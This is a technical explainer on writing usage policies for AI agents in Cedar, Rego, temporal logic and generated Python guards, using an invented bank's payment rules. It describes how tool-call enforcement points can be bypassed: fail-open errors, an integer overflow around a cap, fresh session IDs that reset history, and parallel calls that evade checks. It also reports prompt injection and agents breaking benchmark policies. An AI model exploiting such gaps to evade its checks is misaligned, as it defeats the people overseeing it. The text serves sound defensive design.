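# Cedar, Rego or temporal logic: how expressive a language must be to formalize usage policies for AI agents

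## What a usage policy asks for, and when the current request is not enough

A usage policy for an AI agent is a written set of rules about what the agent may do with the tools a company has given it. Typical rules cap the size of a payment, require an identity check before the agent opens a customer's record, or make the agent ask before it spends money. Many companies already have such documents for their human staff and now want software to apply them to every action an agent takes. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit technology, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. The article describes a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), in preview as of December 2026, in which a language model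 drafts formal rules from company documents and a checker blocks tool calls that break them.

Before a program can evaluate a usage policy, a person or a model has to translate each rule into a formal language, which has a grammar and a fixed meaning. Rules in authorization languages, such as AWS's Cedar and the Open Policy Agent project's Rego, are evaluated against the current request and any data supplied with it. Rules in temporal logics, on which AWS built its newer language Dogwood, are also evaluated against the recorded sequence of earlier actions.

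Authorization languages were mostly enough for ordinary software. Its fixed business logic puts the steps in the right order, so access control could treat each action as an independent event, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. An agent picks its tools, their arguments and their order while it runs, so a call that looks harmless alone can do damage because of the calls before it.

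### Agents, enforcement points and traces

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) adapts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, on which an agent "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Here the model is a language model, which produces only text. A tool call is one request by the model to run a named function with given arguments, for instance `transfer` with a payee and an amount. The function doesn't run until an ordinary program receives the request and runs it, so a company can intervene before that happens.

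The enforcement point is software outside the model that sees each tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for this placement. Prompt instructions and trained habits can fail when the model hallucinates or when an attacker plants commands in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection). Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they scatter the security logic over many services and become hard to audit. AWS instead routes every tool call through a gateway. Brooker adds that this works only if the environment around the agent stops it from sending network traffic anywhere else.

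The check can also run while the model is still generating the call. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), does this and feeds the result back so that the model can produce a compliant call. Wherever the check runs, someone still has to state the rule it applies.

A check that depends on earlier tool calls needs a record of them. Each recorded fact about a call is an event. *Authoring temporal policies*, in AWS's gateway documentation, distinguishes three kinds. A request event carries the call's inputs, a response event carries its inputs and outputs after the tool returns successfully, and an error event marks a call that a policy denied or that failed in the tool. The time-ordered list of events so far is the trace, or history. Here is a short trace for a bank's assistant.

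| Time | Event | Tool | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58:10 | request | `verify_identity` | customer C17 |
| 09:58:41 | response | `verify_identity` | customer C17, verified: true |
| 09:59:02 | request | `read_account` | customer C17 |
| 09:59:03 | response | `read_account` | customer C17, balance $9,140 |
| 10:01:20 | request | `ask_confirmation` | customer C17, payee Alder, $400 |
| 10:01:55 | response | `ask_confirmation` | customer C17, payee Alder, $400, confirmed: true |
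| 10:02:01 | request | `transfer` | customer C17, payee Alder, $400 |
| 10:02:03 | response | `transfer` | customer C17, payee Alder, $400, done |
| 10:04:30 | request | `transfer` | customer C17, payee Alder, $400 |
| 10:04:30 | error | `transfer` | customer C17, payee Alder, $400, denied |

The agent requested the same transfer at 10:02:01 and at 10:04:30. The enforcement point allowed the first request and blocked the second because the customer had confirmed only one payment, and the first transfer had used up that confirmation.

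Request and response need separate entries because time passes between them, and agents often issue several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 before any has settled, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because there are no responses to count yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

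A session is the group of calls whose events count as one trace, so whoever sets its boundaries decides which past events a rule can consider. In AWS's gateway, the caller chooses the session ID and sends it with each request, and a new ID starts an empty history. A limit of three calls per session therefore restricts a cooperative agent but, as AWS's *Temporal policies* warns, does not apply across all of a caller's sessions.

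The trace also records only actions that pass through the enforcement point. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that routes shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints, all of which write to one shared history. A rule can then block outbound web requests after the agent has read from a customer-data directory, however it read the file. But reads of files that the user grants to the agent directly never reach the policy engine or its history, so a rule cannot take them into account.

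Missing entries can also make a rule too strict. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. The recordings contain no approval events, so the rules in effect prohibited every payment. The researchers blame the recordings and not the logic, which seems right.

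A policy's verdict also depends on what counts as an event. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a policy checker for tool-using agents, does not treat text in tool outputs as evidence. An e-mail in the customer's inbox that says "I approve this payment" is therefore not a confirmation, since anyone could have sent it. The confirmation in the table above counts because it is the response from a tool whose only function is to ask the customer.

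### The example policy

Suppose the bank's assistant has eight tools, the four in the trace above plus `open_document`, `send_mail`, `open_dispute` and `answer_dispute`. `open_document` returns the document's confidentiality label. A session may involve more than one customer. The bank's policy has seven clauses.

- R1: No single transfer may exceed $2,500.
- R2: Verify a customer's identity before reading that customer's account.
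- R3: Obtain the customer's confirmation of payee and amount before each transfer. One confirmation covers one transfer and lapses after an hour.
- R4: Make at most three transfers in any five minutes.
- R5: Transfers may total at most $5,000 in any 24 hours.
- R6: After opening a confidential document, send no mail outside the company for the rest of the session.
- R7: Answer every opened dispute before the session ends.

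The bank is invented, but its rules resemble published ones. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through a retail bank's document with a $2,500 limit on refunds, an identity check for the same account within the past 15 minutes, a cap of $50,000 on transfers over 12 hours and a limit of three refunds an hour against one account. The gateway's documentation includes examples of three transfers in five minutes and a one-use approval. R6 has the same form as the customer-data rule from Strands Box. All of these examples come from a company that sells or gives away the enforcement software, so they show which rules it expects customers to bring, but not how often real documents contain them.

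The detail in R3 addresses failures seen in practice. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories, since fixed, about failed approvals in three deployed agent products. In twelve, the approval did not cover the action the agent carried out, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it rested on had changed. R3 addresses the first problem fairly directly by naming the payee and the amount. Its one-hour limit is a cruder remedy for the second, because the facts can change within the hour.

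R4 does not specify whether a transfer that the enforcement point blocked counts towards the limit of three. AWS advises policy writers to state whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, and in its refund example a denied attempt still counts towards the limit of three. But the gateway's documentation describes a request event as one recorded for each *authorized* request, which on a plain reading excludes denied requests. If blocked transfers count, an agent that keeps retrying keeps itself locked out, whereas if they don't, it can try again as soon as the oldest transfer drops out of the window. The bank has to choose between these readings before anyone can say whether a formula for R4 is correct.

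### What it means to express a clause

Once its wording is settled, a clause determines a verdict for every situation in which the agent might make a call. A situation consists of a history *h*, which is the trace up to that moment, and a request *r*, which comprises the tool, its arguments, the caller's identity and the current time. The clause's verdict, C(*h*, *r*), is either allow or deny. A formal rule F expresses the clause if F(*h*, *r*) = C(*h*, *r*) for every *h* and *r*. A language can express the clause if such an F can be written in it.

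Under this definition, a rule must allow what the policy allows as well as block what it forbids. A rule that blocks every transfer never lets through a violation of R3, but it does not express R3, because it also blocks the transfers that customers have confirmed. A rule can also compile without meaning what its author intended. The validator in AWS's authoring service checks that a generated policy parses and that every name in it exists among the agent's tools, but AWS leaves it to the document's owner to check the meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The figure may not carry over to access rules, but the kind of error is the same.

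A stateless rule is a restricted kind of F. Its verdict, f(*r*, *d*), depends only on the request *r* and the data *d* that the surrounding software supplies with it, such as the customer's account type or a list of blocked payees. Cedar works this way, and AWS considers this an advantage because identical requests always get the same decision, whatever the order of evaluation or the state of the system. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes all the checks in its gateway before Dogwood as "stateless by design". The restriction helps auditors, who can replay a decision from one request, but it also rules out certain clauses, which a simple test identifies.

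In the two-history test, two histories *h*₁ and *h*₂ lead up to the same request *r*, with the same supplied data *d*. If the clause allows *r* after one history and denies it after the other, no stateless rule over that data can express the clause, because such a rule's decision depends only on *r* and *d*.

1. Suppose some stateless rule f expresses the clause C.
2. Since *r* and *d* are the same in both cases, f(*r*, *d*) = C(*h*₁, *r*) and f(*r*, *d*) = C(*h*₂, *r*).
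3. Then C(*h*₁, *r*) = C(*h*₂, *r*), which contradicts the assumption that the verdicts differ.

The argument also applies outside Cedar and Rego, since any Python function that receives only *r* and *d* fails in the same way. The request includes the time, so a valid pair must end at the same time of day. The two transfers in the trace above are therefore not quite a pair, because a stateless rule could tell 10:02:01 from 10:04:30, although such a rule would be useless.

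The result of the test also depends on the supplied data. If the surrounding software counts recent transfers and includes the count in *d*, then two histories with different counts no longer come with the same data, so they no longer form such a pair. The history still matters, but another program now keeps track of it.

The converse also holds. If no such pair exists, the verdict is a function of *r* and *d*, so a stateless rule has all the information it needs. A particular language may still be unable to express that rule. For example, "Deny wire transfers on weekends and U.S. federal bank holidays" does not depend on earlier tool calls, but AWS gives it as a rule that Dogwood cannot state, because Dogwood has no day-of-week function or holiday calendar.

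### The seven clauses under the test

R1 can be decided from the current request alone. A transfer of $2,600 breaks it and a transfer of $2,400 does not, whatever happened earlier, so comparing the amount with $2,500 expresses the whole clause.

The other six fail when the supplied data contains nothing about earlier calls. The table gives one pair of histories for each, except R3, which has three. Every request arrives at 10:20, each row applies only the clause named in it, and each history lists only the relevant events. All transfers in the histories were completed, so the pairs for R4 and R5 hold whether or not blocked attempts count.

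| Clause | Request at 10:20 | Allowed after this history | Denied after this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | `read_account`, customer C17 | C17 passed the identity check | C42 passed the identity check |
| R3, payee | `transfer`, Alder, $400 | Customer confirmed Alder, $400, at 10:15 | Customer confirmed Birch, $400, at 10:15 |
| R3, one use | `transfer`, Alder, $400 | Customer confirmed Alder, $400, at 10:15 | The same, then a transfer of $400 to Alder at 10:16 |
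| R3, lapse | `transfer`, Alder, $400 | Customer confirmed Alder, $400, at 09:50 | Customer confirmed Alder, $400, at 09:10 |
| R4 | `transfer`, Alder, $400 | Transfers at 10:16 and 10:18 | Transfers at 10:16, 10:17 and 10:18 |
| R5 | `transfer`, Alder, $2,000 | $2,000 at 09:00 | $2,000 at 08:00 and $2,000 at 09:00 |
| R6 | `send_mail` to an outside address | Agent opened a public brochure | Agent opened a document with the label "confidential" |
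| R7 | `end_session` | Dispute D5 opened and answered | Dispute D5 opened, no answer |

The pairs also suggest how much of the past each clause needs. Both histories in the R2 row contain a successful identity check, so a supplied flag meaning "somebody passed" would not distinguish them, and the data has to name the customer. R6 needs only a single yes-or-no fact, because one confidential document changes the verdict to deny for the rest of the session. R3 is harder because its verdict can switch between deny and allow many times, and a rule that gets the payee right may still fail on reuse or on the lapse.

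R4 depends on the times of the transfers in the session as well as their number. Three transfers between 10:16 and 10:18 block the request at 10:20, while three between 10:05 and 10:07 do not. R5 requires a running total, which a cap on single payments cannot replace. Each $2,000 transfer in the row is well within R1, but the three together come to $6,000.

Kekatos and colleagues classify agent policies in a similar way. Their action-local policies need only the current call, as R1 does. Relational history-dependent policies connect the call with data from earlier in the trace. R2, R6 and the payee part of R3 are of this kind. Metric history-dependent policies add a limit on how far back an event counts, as R4, R5 and the lapse in R3 do.

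R7 fits none of these groups well. Its row in the table assumes that the session ends through a tool call, `end_session`, which the enforcement point can refuse. Often the session ends because the customer closes the window or the connection drops, and then there is no request to allow or block. Even where `end_session` exists, refusing it only keeps the session open. An enforcement point that can only allow or block requests cannot make the agent answer the dispute. AWS makes the same distinction using a rule that a Social Security number be redacted from a note before storage. A policy engine can deny the filing, but it does not edit the note.

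Some clauses, such as "give no investment advice", depend on the meaning of text. In any of these languages, a rule for such a clause needs a classifier, a separate program that outputs a label for the text or a score that the rule compares with a threshold.

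## Rules about a single request in Cedar and Rego

Cedar and Rego can both express R1, the $2,500 cap on a single transfer, in a few lines. They differ in how they handle malformed requests, in what a rule can compute, and in speed.

### How Cedar decides

A Cedar request consists of a principal, an action, a resource and a context. For the bank, the principal is the user or agent making the call, the action is the tool, and the resource is whatever the tool acts on, such as an account. The context is a record of other facts about the request, such as the time and the tool's arguments. The enforcement point also supplies entity data, which includes the attributes and group memberships of each user, team or account.

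A rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope then says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and optional `when` and `unless` conditions narrow it further. For a given request, each rule evaluates to true, false or an error. Cedar's documentation describes how the engine combines the results:

1. If any forbid rule is true, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, the decision is Allow.
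3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

The third step makes Cedar deny by default, and the first prevents a new permit rule from cancelling a forbid rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that no rule refers to another, so an auditor can read each one separately.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) state in *Cedar*, the paper that presents the language, that the engine always terminates and gives the same decision for the same request, entity data and rules. They wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the model denies by default and that forbid overrides permit. The working engine is a separate Rust program, which the team tests by comparing its answers with the model's on the same generated inputs. This testing has exposed nearly two dozen bugs.

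Here is R1 in Cedar. The context gives the amount in whole cents because Cedar's `>` doesn't work on decimals, which have their own comparison functions.

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.amount_cents > 250000 };
```

The first rule permits everything, because R1 by itself restricts only transfers. Suppose the agent asks to send Alder $2,400. The forbid rule covers the action, but 240,000 cents is not greater than 250,000, so the rule is false. The permit rule is true, so Cedar returns Allow. If the agent asks to send $2,600 instead, the forbid rule is true and Cedar returns Deny, even though the permit rule is still true.

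The forbid rule stops working if the amount is missing from the context. This could happen if the tool's developers rename the field and the enforcement point no longer supplies `amount_cents`. The rule then reads an attribute that doesn't exist and ends in an error. Cedar skips rules that end in errors, which leaves only the permit rule, so it allows a transfer of any size. Cedar's designers considered denying every request on which some rule fails, but decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules could start refusing everything once somebody added a faulty 101st.

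R1 is safer with the condition turned round:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context has amount_cents && context.amount_cents <= 250000 };
```

If the amount is missing, `has` is false, so the exception does not apply and Cedar denies the transfer. If the amount is text, the transfer still goes through, because comparing text with a number causes an error and Cedar again skips the rule.

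Cedar offers two defences against this. First, a schema declares which fields each action's context contains and their types, and a validator checks the rules against it before deployment. The validator would reject the first version of R1 if the schema marked the amount as optional. But its guarantee covers only requests that match the schema, and the engine does not use the schema when it evaluates a request, so the enforcement point has to check that requests match. Second, Cedar returns a list of the rules that failed to evaluate with each decision, and the enforcement point can refuse any transfer if the list is not empty. One broken rule would then stop all payments, but for a bank that is probably better than letting them through unchecked.

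### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar's conditions can use comparisons, and/or/not, if-then-else, addition, subtraction, multiplication, wildcard matching on text and membership tests on sets. They have no loops, and authors cannot define their own functions. Cedar has no operator that counts or sums the elements of a collection, and its rules cannot change stored data.

Cedar's designers left these things out deliberately. Cutler and colleagues wanted the language to be expressive, fast, safe and open to precise analysis, and they argue that expressiveness works against the other three. A more powerful construct may run slowly, and an analysis tool may be unable to prove anything exact about rules that use it. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that, without loops, the number of steps in an evaluation is usually proportional to the size of the input,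 and to its square in the worst case, which involves certain set operations. It also explains that because rules can't change stored data, an engine can evaluate them in parallel and in any order.

Cedar also cannot check whether all port numbers in a set that arrives with the request are at least 8000. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed a fairly modest extension that would allow tests like this on every element of a set. The Cedar team accepted the proposal in November 2023, revised it, and rejected it in May 2024 after finding that even the revised operators ruled out exact analysis. Allowing comparisons only with constants might have solved the problem, but the team doubted that the operators would then be useful enough.

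The bank would run into this gap if `send_mail` accepted several recipients. Whether every recipient is inside the company depends only on that request, but Cedar cannot check the ending of each address in a set of unknown size. The bank could list all permitted addresses in the rule and test whether the list contains every recipient, which is practical for twenty colleagues but not for twenty thousand. Otherwise the enforcement point has to check the addresses and pass Cedar the result as a single true-or-false field.

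Later releases have not removed this limitation. According to Cedar's version history, version 4.2 (January 2025) added `isEmpty`, which tests whether a set is empty, and version 4.3 (April 2025) added types for dates and times. In the Cedar source code of June 2026, the operators that compare an element or a set with another set still test only membership. A company that uses Cedar through a hosted service may also have to wait for new features. Cedar added the `is` operator, which tests an entity's type, in December 2023, but AWS's hosted authorization service did not support it until August 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Verified Permissions now supports Cedar 4.5* (2025).

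### How Rego decides

Rego has no built-in principal, action or resource. The enforcement point sends a document called `input`, which can contain any arrangement of nested fields and lists, to Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine that runs Rego. OPA keeps other documents, such as customer lists or team rosters, under `data`.

A Rego rule is a query over these documents. As Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains, a rule gives a name a value if every expression in its body is true. When the body contains variables, OPA searches for values that make all the expressions true together. If several rules share a name, only one needs to succeed. If none does, the name is undefined, meaning it has no value, unless the author has set a default.

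```
package bank

default allow := false

allow if input.tool != "transfer"

allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer"
    input.amount_cents <= 250000
}
```

For a transfer of $2,400, the first `allow` rule fails and the second succeeds, so `allow` is true. At $2,600 both fail, so `allow` defaults to false. `allow` is also false for a transfer without an amount, because a comparison with an undefined value is undefined and the rule's body fails.

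Rego's safer result here depends on how the author wrote the rule. Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego has no built-in notion of allow or deny, so each author chooses a convention. A common one collects reasons for refusal in a set named `deny`, and the enforcement point allows the call if the set is empty. If a rule adds a reason when the amount exceeds the cap, a missing amount produces no reason and the transfer goes ahead, as in the first Cedar version.

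Open Policy Agent's documentation describes a less obvious case of the same failure. A deny rule checks a user's location and uses the function `sprintf` to insert the user's name into its error message. If the name is undefined, the rule produces no denial, even though the decision doesn't depend on the name. The documentation now recommends string interpolation instead, which prints `<undefined>` in place of the missing value and lets the rule succeed.

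Searching for variable values also lets Rego combine documents. Suppose the bank allows transfers only to payees that the customer has registered:

```
known_payee if {
    some p in data.payees
    p.customer == input.customer
    p.name == input.payee
}
```

The variable `p` must refer to the same record on every line, so a payee that a different customer registered does not count. Database programmers call this a join. Cedar cannot search records this way, but it can express the rule if the entity data already lists each customer's registered payees.

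Rego's search can mislead an author who wants to exclude something. For example, the condition `some b in data.blocked` followed by `input.payee != b` is true if any entry on the list of blocked payees differs from the payee, so with two different names on the list it never blocks anyone. The author needs `not input.payee in data.blocked`, or the keyword `every`, which requires a condition to hold for each element.

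Rego descends from Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets them follow chains, such as from an employee to a team to the department it belongs to. OPA's compiler rejects such recursive rules to prevent a rule from calling itself forever. Cutler and colleagues list recursive rules among Rego's strengths, which is wrong for OPA. Their own Rego code follows chains of teams with a built-in function, `graph.reachable`.

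Rego policies can define their own functions and call many built-in ones. The function `time.now_ns` reads the clock, and `http.send` sends a request to another service and returns the reply for use in the decision. A rule that calls either function can give different answers for the same `input` and `data`, which Cedar's design prevents. A service called through `http.send` could also store earlier tool calls. To replay a decision that used either function, an auditor needs a record of what the function returned. For tests, the keyword `with` can replace these functions with fixed values.

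### What both can express, and what only Rego can

Cedar and Rego can both express much of what companies need from access rules. The table gives a Cedar condition and a Rego condition for each of four common kinds of rule, using the bank's field names.

| Rule | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Role: only the payments team may call the tool | `principal in Team::"payments"` | `input.agent in data.teams.payments` |
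| Argument range: the amount is above zero and within the cap | `context.amount_cents > 0 && context.amount_cents <= 250000` | `input.amount_cents > 0` and `input.amount_cents <= 250000`, on separate lines |
| Relation: an agent may open only accounts assigned to it | `resource.agent == principal` | `data.accounts[input.account].agent == input.agent` |
| Time of day: only before 17:00 UTC | `context.now.toTime() < duration("17h")` | `time.clock(time.now_ns())[0] < 17` |

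Cedar's `in` follows nested groups, but the Rego condition in the first row finds only direct members of the team. In the last row, Cedar takes the time from the request and Rego reads the clock itself, though a Rego author could also take the time from `input`. Rego also has a weekday function, so it can express the ban on wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays if `data` contains a list of the holidays. Cedar has no weekday function, so the enforcement point would have to supply the day.

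Totals over a list separate the two languages more sharply. Suppose the bank adds a tool, `transfer_batch`, that takes a list of payments in one call, and caps the whole batch at $2,500. No earlier call matters, so the clause passes the two-history test. Rego can express it with `sum`, one of the aggregate functions in Open Policy Agent's language specification, and a comprehension, which builds a collection from a query:

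```
package batch

default allow := false

total := sum([p.amount_cents | some p in input.payments])

allow if total <= 250000
```

The square brackets build an array, which keeps duplicates, so three payments of $1,000 add up to $3,000 and the rule blocks the batch. Curly brackets would build a set, where the three equal amounts become one, and the batch would go through with a total of $1,000. The rule also needs a check that every payment has an amount, because the comprehension leaves out payments without one.

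Cedar cannot add up a list of unknown length. It can add a fixed number of named fields, so it could check a batch of at most three payments if the enforcement point passed the amounts as `first`, `second` and `third`. However, Cedar's documentation warns that a sum outside the range of its 64-bit integers is an error, and Cedar ignores a forbid rule that produces an error. An agent could therefore bypass the cap by entering a second amount large enough to cause an overflow, unless the permit rule contained the same sum and so failed too. It is simpler for the enforcement point to compute the total and put it in the context, but part of the clause is then in ordinary program code, where someone reading the Cedar rules will not see how it works.

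### The speed comparison

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source system that grants access by following relations between users and objects. They wrote the access rules for three example applications in all three languages and checked that the engines gave the same answers. Two of the applications, modelled on Google Drive and GitHub, came from OpenFGA's examples. The third was TinyTodo, a to-do list application they use to illustrate Cedar.

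For each application and data size, the researchers generated 200 random sets of users, groups and documents and ran 500 random requests against each, for a total of 100,000 requests per measurement. With all rules and data already in memory, they timed only the decision, excluding data loading, rule parsing and network traffic. The table shows how many times faster Cedar was, based on median times averaged over all data sizes.

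| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive model | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GitHub model | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| TinyTodo | 35.2 | 42.8 |

Cedar's speed advantage over Rego and OpenFGA grew with the amount of data. When the Google Drive model went from 5 to 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds, while Cedar's rose from 4 to 5. OpenFGA's median rose from 89 to 219 microseconds, but its slowest one per cent of requests took at least 3,012 microseconds at the larger size, compared with 1,933 for Rego.

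All fifteen authors did the work at AWS, which develops Cedar, and their examples favour it. All three example applications depend on chains of membership, which Cedar and OpenFGA handle with built-in operators and Rego with a graph search inside the policy. The researchers acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the chains in advance, although that moves part of the access logic out of the policy. They also report that OpenFGA's developers intended its in-memory store mainly for debugging and had not optimized it. The tests used Cedar 3.0.1 and Rego 0.61.0, and both languages have since had major releases.

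Worst-case running time depends less on the choice of examples. Cutler and colleagues say Rego's running time is polynomial in typical use and exponential in the worst case, and they warn that small changes to a policy can affect speed in surprising ways. Rego's documentation advises policy writers to keep to a "linear fragment" of the language, but they complain that the documentation does not define this fragment precisely.

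Cedar also saves time by skipping rules whose scope names a different principal or resource. With many rules of the form "this user may write to this repository", skipping made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average. Cedar can't skip R1 this way because R1 names only an action, so it must consider R1 on every call, including calls that read an account or send mail.

For a rule as simple as R1, the difference in speed hardly matters, because a language model usually takes far longer than even Rego's 676 microseconds to write the tool call that the rule checks.

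## Giving a stateless engine the history as data

A company that already uses Cedar or Open Policy Agent may not need a temporal language for a clause such as R4, which allows at most three transfers in any five minutes. The host program (the software around the policy engine) can record earlier calls and send a summary of them with each request, as a yes-or-no flag, a counter or a list of events. The engine still decides from the request and the supplied data, as in the previous section, but it can now check R4 using that data.

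The main reason to pass the history in as data is to keep the engine's tools. AWS has an analysis tool for Cedar that finds contradictory rules and checks whether an edited policy allows more than the old one. The tool treats a count of recent transfers as an ordinary integer field. Dogwood's conditions on earlier events do not support such analysis, and according to InfoQ that is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Dogwood nevertheless also works by filling a Cedar context field from recorded events.

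### R4 with a counter in Cedar

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from AWS for building agents, can evaluate Cedar rules before each tool call. It puts facts about the session in `context.session`, including `call_count`, a counter that it keeps for each tool. A first attempt at R4 is short:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.session.call_count > 3 };
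```

The threshold needs care because the count evidently includes the call being decided. An example in Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* permits e-mails while the count is below 5 and lets four through. In *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) set the condition to `call_count < 3` and asked an agent to write to three people. Two e-mails went out, and Cedar refused the third. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents a similar counter for rules written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings.

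The rule above limits the agent to three transfers per session, which is not R4. If the agent made three transfers between 10:05 and 10:07, R4 allows another at 10:20, but the counter blocks it, along with every later transfer in the session. The bank can get a five-minute count by writing a `context_enricher`, a function whose output Strands Agents adds to `context.session` before each decision:

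```
completed = []                 # times of completed transfers, in seconds

def record_transfer():         # the transfer tool calls this on success
    completed.append(time.time())

def add_recent(ctx):           # Strands Agents calls this before deciding
    now = time.time()
    return {"recent_transfers": sum(now - t < 300 for t in completed)}
```

The Cedar rule then tests the new field:

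```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context.session has recent_transfers &&
         context.session.recent_transfers < 3 };
```

This count leaves out the pending call, so the limit is now "fewer than three". Strands Agents denies the call if a Cedar rule ends in an error, which is stricter than Cedar's own practice of skipping the rule. By default, an error inside `add_recent` stops the program with an exception, but the developer can choose `deny` or `proceed` instead. With `proceed`, the transfer goes ahead whenever the count is unavailable, for example because the database that stores the times is down.

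### R4 as a count over events in Rego

Cedar cannot count the elements of a list, so the host has to do the counting. Rego can, so the host can send the events themselves:

```
package ratelimit

default allow := false

allow if input.tool != "transfer"

recent contains e.id if {
    some e in input.events
    e.tool == "transfer"
    e.kind == "response"
    e.time_ns > input.now_ns - 300000000000
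}

allow if {
    is_array(input.events)
    is_number(input.now_ns)
    count(recent) < 3
}
```

The set `recent` collects the IDs of transfers that returned a result in the last five minutes (300 billion nanoseconds). The two type checks keep the rule from failing open. Without them, if the host forgot to send `events` or `now_ns`, no event would satisfy the conditions, the set would be empty, and the rule would allow every transfer.

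This version lets a policy reviewer see more of R4, because the rule contains both the length of the window and the choice between counting results and counting requests. Other clauses can use the same list. For R2, the rule checks for a `verify_identity` response whose customer equals `input.customer`. But the host has to send a growing list with each call, or at least the part of it that some rule might need.

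### R4 in generated Python

A general-purpose language can do the counting, the comparison and the database query in one function. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues had language models write such functions, which they call ToolGuards (*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, 2025). A model first reads the policy document, attaches each rule to the tools it governs, and writes examples of requests that comply with or break the rule. After another step turns these examples into tests, a model writes a Python guard for each tool and revises it until the tests pass or the attempts run out.

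The guard runs just before its tool and can read the call's arguments, the chat history and the results of read-only functions. If the bank offered a function that lists recent transfers, a guard for R4 could look like this:

```
def guard_transfer(args, history, bank):
    since = bank.now() - timedelta(minutes=5)
    if len(bank.list_transfers("assistant", since)) >= 3:
        raise PolicyViolation("three transfers in the last five minutes")
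```

Zwerdling and colleagues tried their method on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data. Guards written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these tests on average when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. They also ran agents on 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in all ten attempts on five of these tasks without guards, and on eleven with the generated guards. Newer models probably write better guards than the 2024 and 2025 models in this study.

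In the tests, guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on requests they should have blocked. The researchers traced this to invented code that crashed the guard. A crashed guard blocks every call, so it passes every test that expects a refusal and can seem safe without being useful.

Python places no limit on what a guard can compute from the information it receives. AWS objects that such code is hard to analyse, may have side effects and may never finish. The guards of Zwerdling and colleagues also run only when the agent calls a tool, so they cannot catch an agent that fails to make a required call, such as the one R7 requires.

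### The update step and the decision

In all three versions, R4 consists of an update step, which keeps the record, and a decision, which reads it. The first section defined a clause by its verdict C(*h*, *r*) on a request *r* after a history *h*. Let *s*₀ be the summary before anything has happened, and let U be the update step, which combines the old summary with a new event:

*s*ₙ = U(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

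The decision is a stateless rule f(*r*, *s*ₙ). The pair (U, f) expresses the clause if f(*r*, *s*ₙ) = C(*h*, *r*) for every request *r* and every history *h* = *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ. If either U or f is faulty, the pair does not express the clause.

The two-history test from the first section also applies to the summary. A plain counter fails the test for R4 because its value is 3 whether the three transfers are old or recent.

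The times of the three latest transfers are enough to decide R4, however long the session. At least three transfers fall within the last five minutes exactly when the third-latest does, so the engine only has to check whether that transfer is less than five minutes old.

The versions differ in how much of the clause they leave in the host program.

| Version of R4 | Host program | Policy or guard |
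|---|---|---|
| Cedar with a supplied count | Records transfers, chooses which ones count, applies the five-minute window | Compares a number with three |
| Rego with an event list | Records events, sends them with the current time | Selects completed transfers, applies the window, compares |
| Python guard | Records transfers in the bank's own ledger | Queries the ledger, applies the window, compares |

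### How the two halves come apart

Timing is one source of error. In the Cedar version, the list grows only when a transfer succeeds, so the count is too low between approval and completion. Any request decided in that gap uses the old count. If two calls are decided at once, both may go through based on the same count of two earlier transfers.

Agents sometimes issue several tool calls at once. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) tested three commercial models on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's policies allow only one tool call at a time, but about a third of the airline turns with tool calls, and a fifth of the retail ones, contained several. The retail rules also forbid changing an order's address after modifying its items. Agents did this eleven times in 1,368 retail runs without enforcement, and in eight of these cases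 both calls were in the same batch. An enforcement point that decided on a whole batch before running any of it would find no completed modification on record and would allow the address change.

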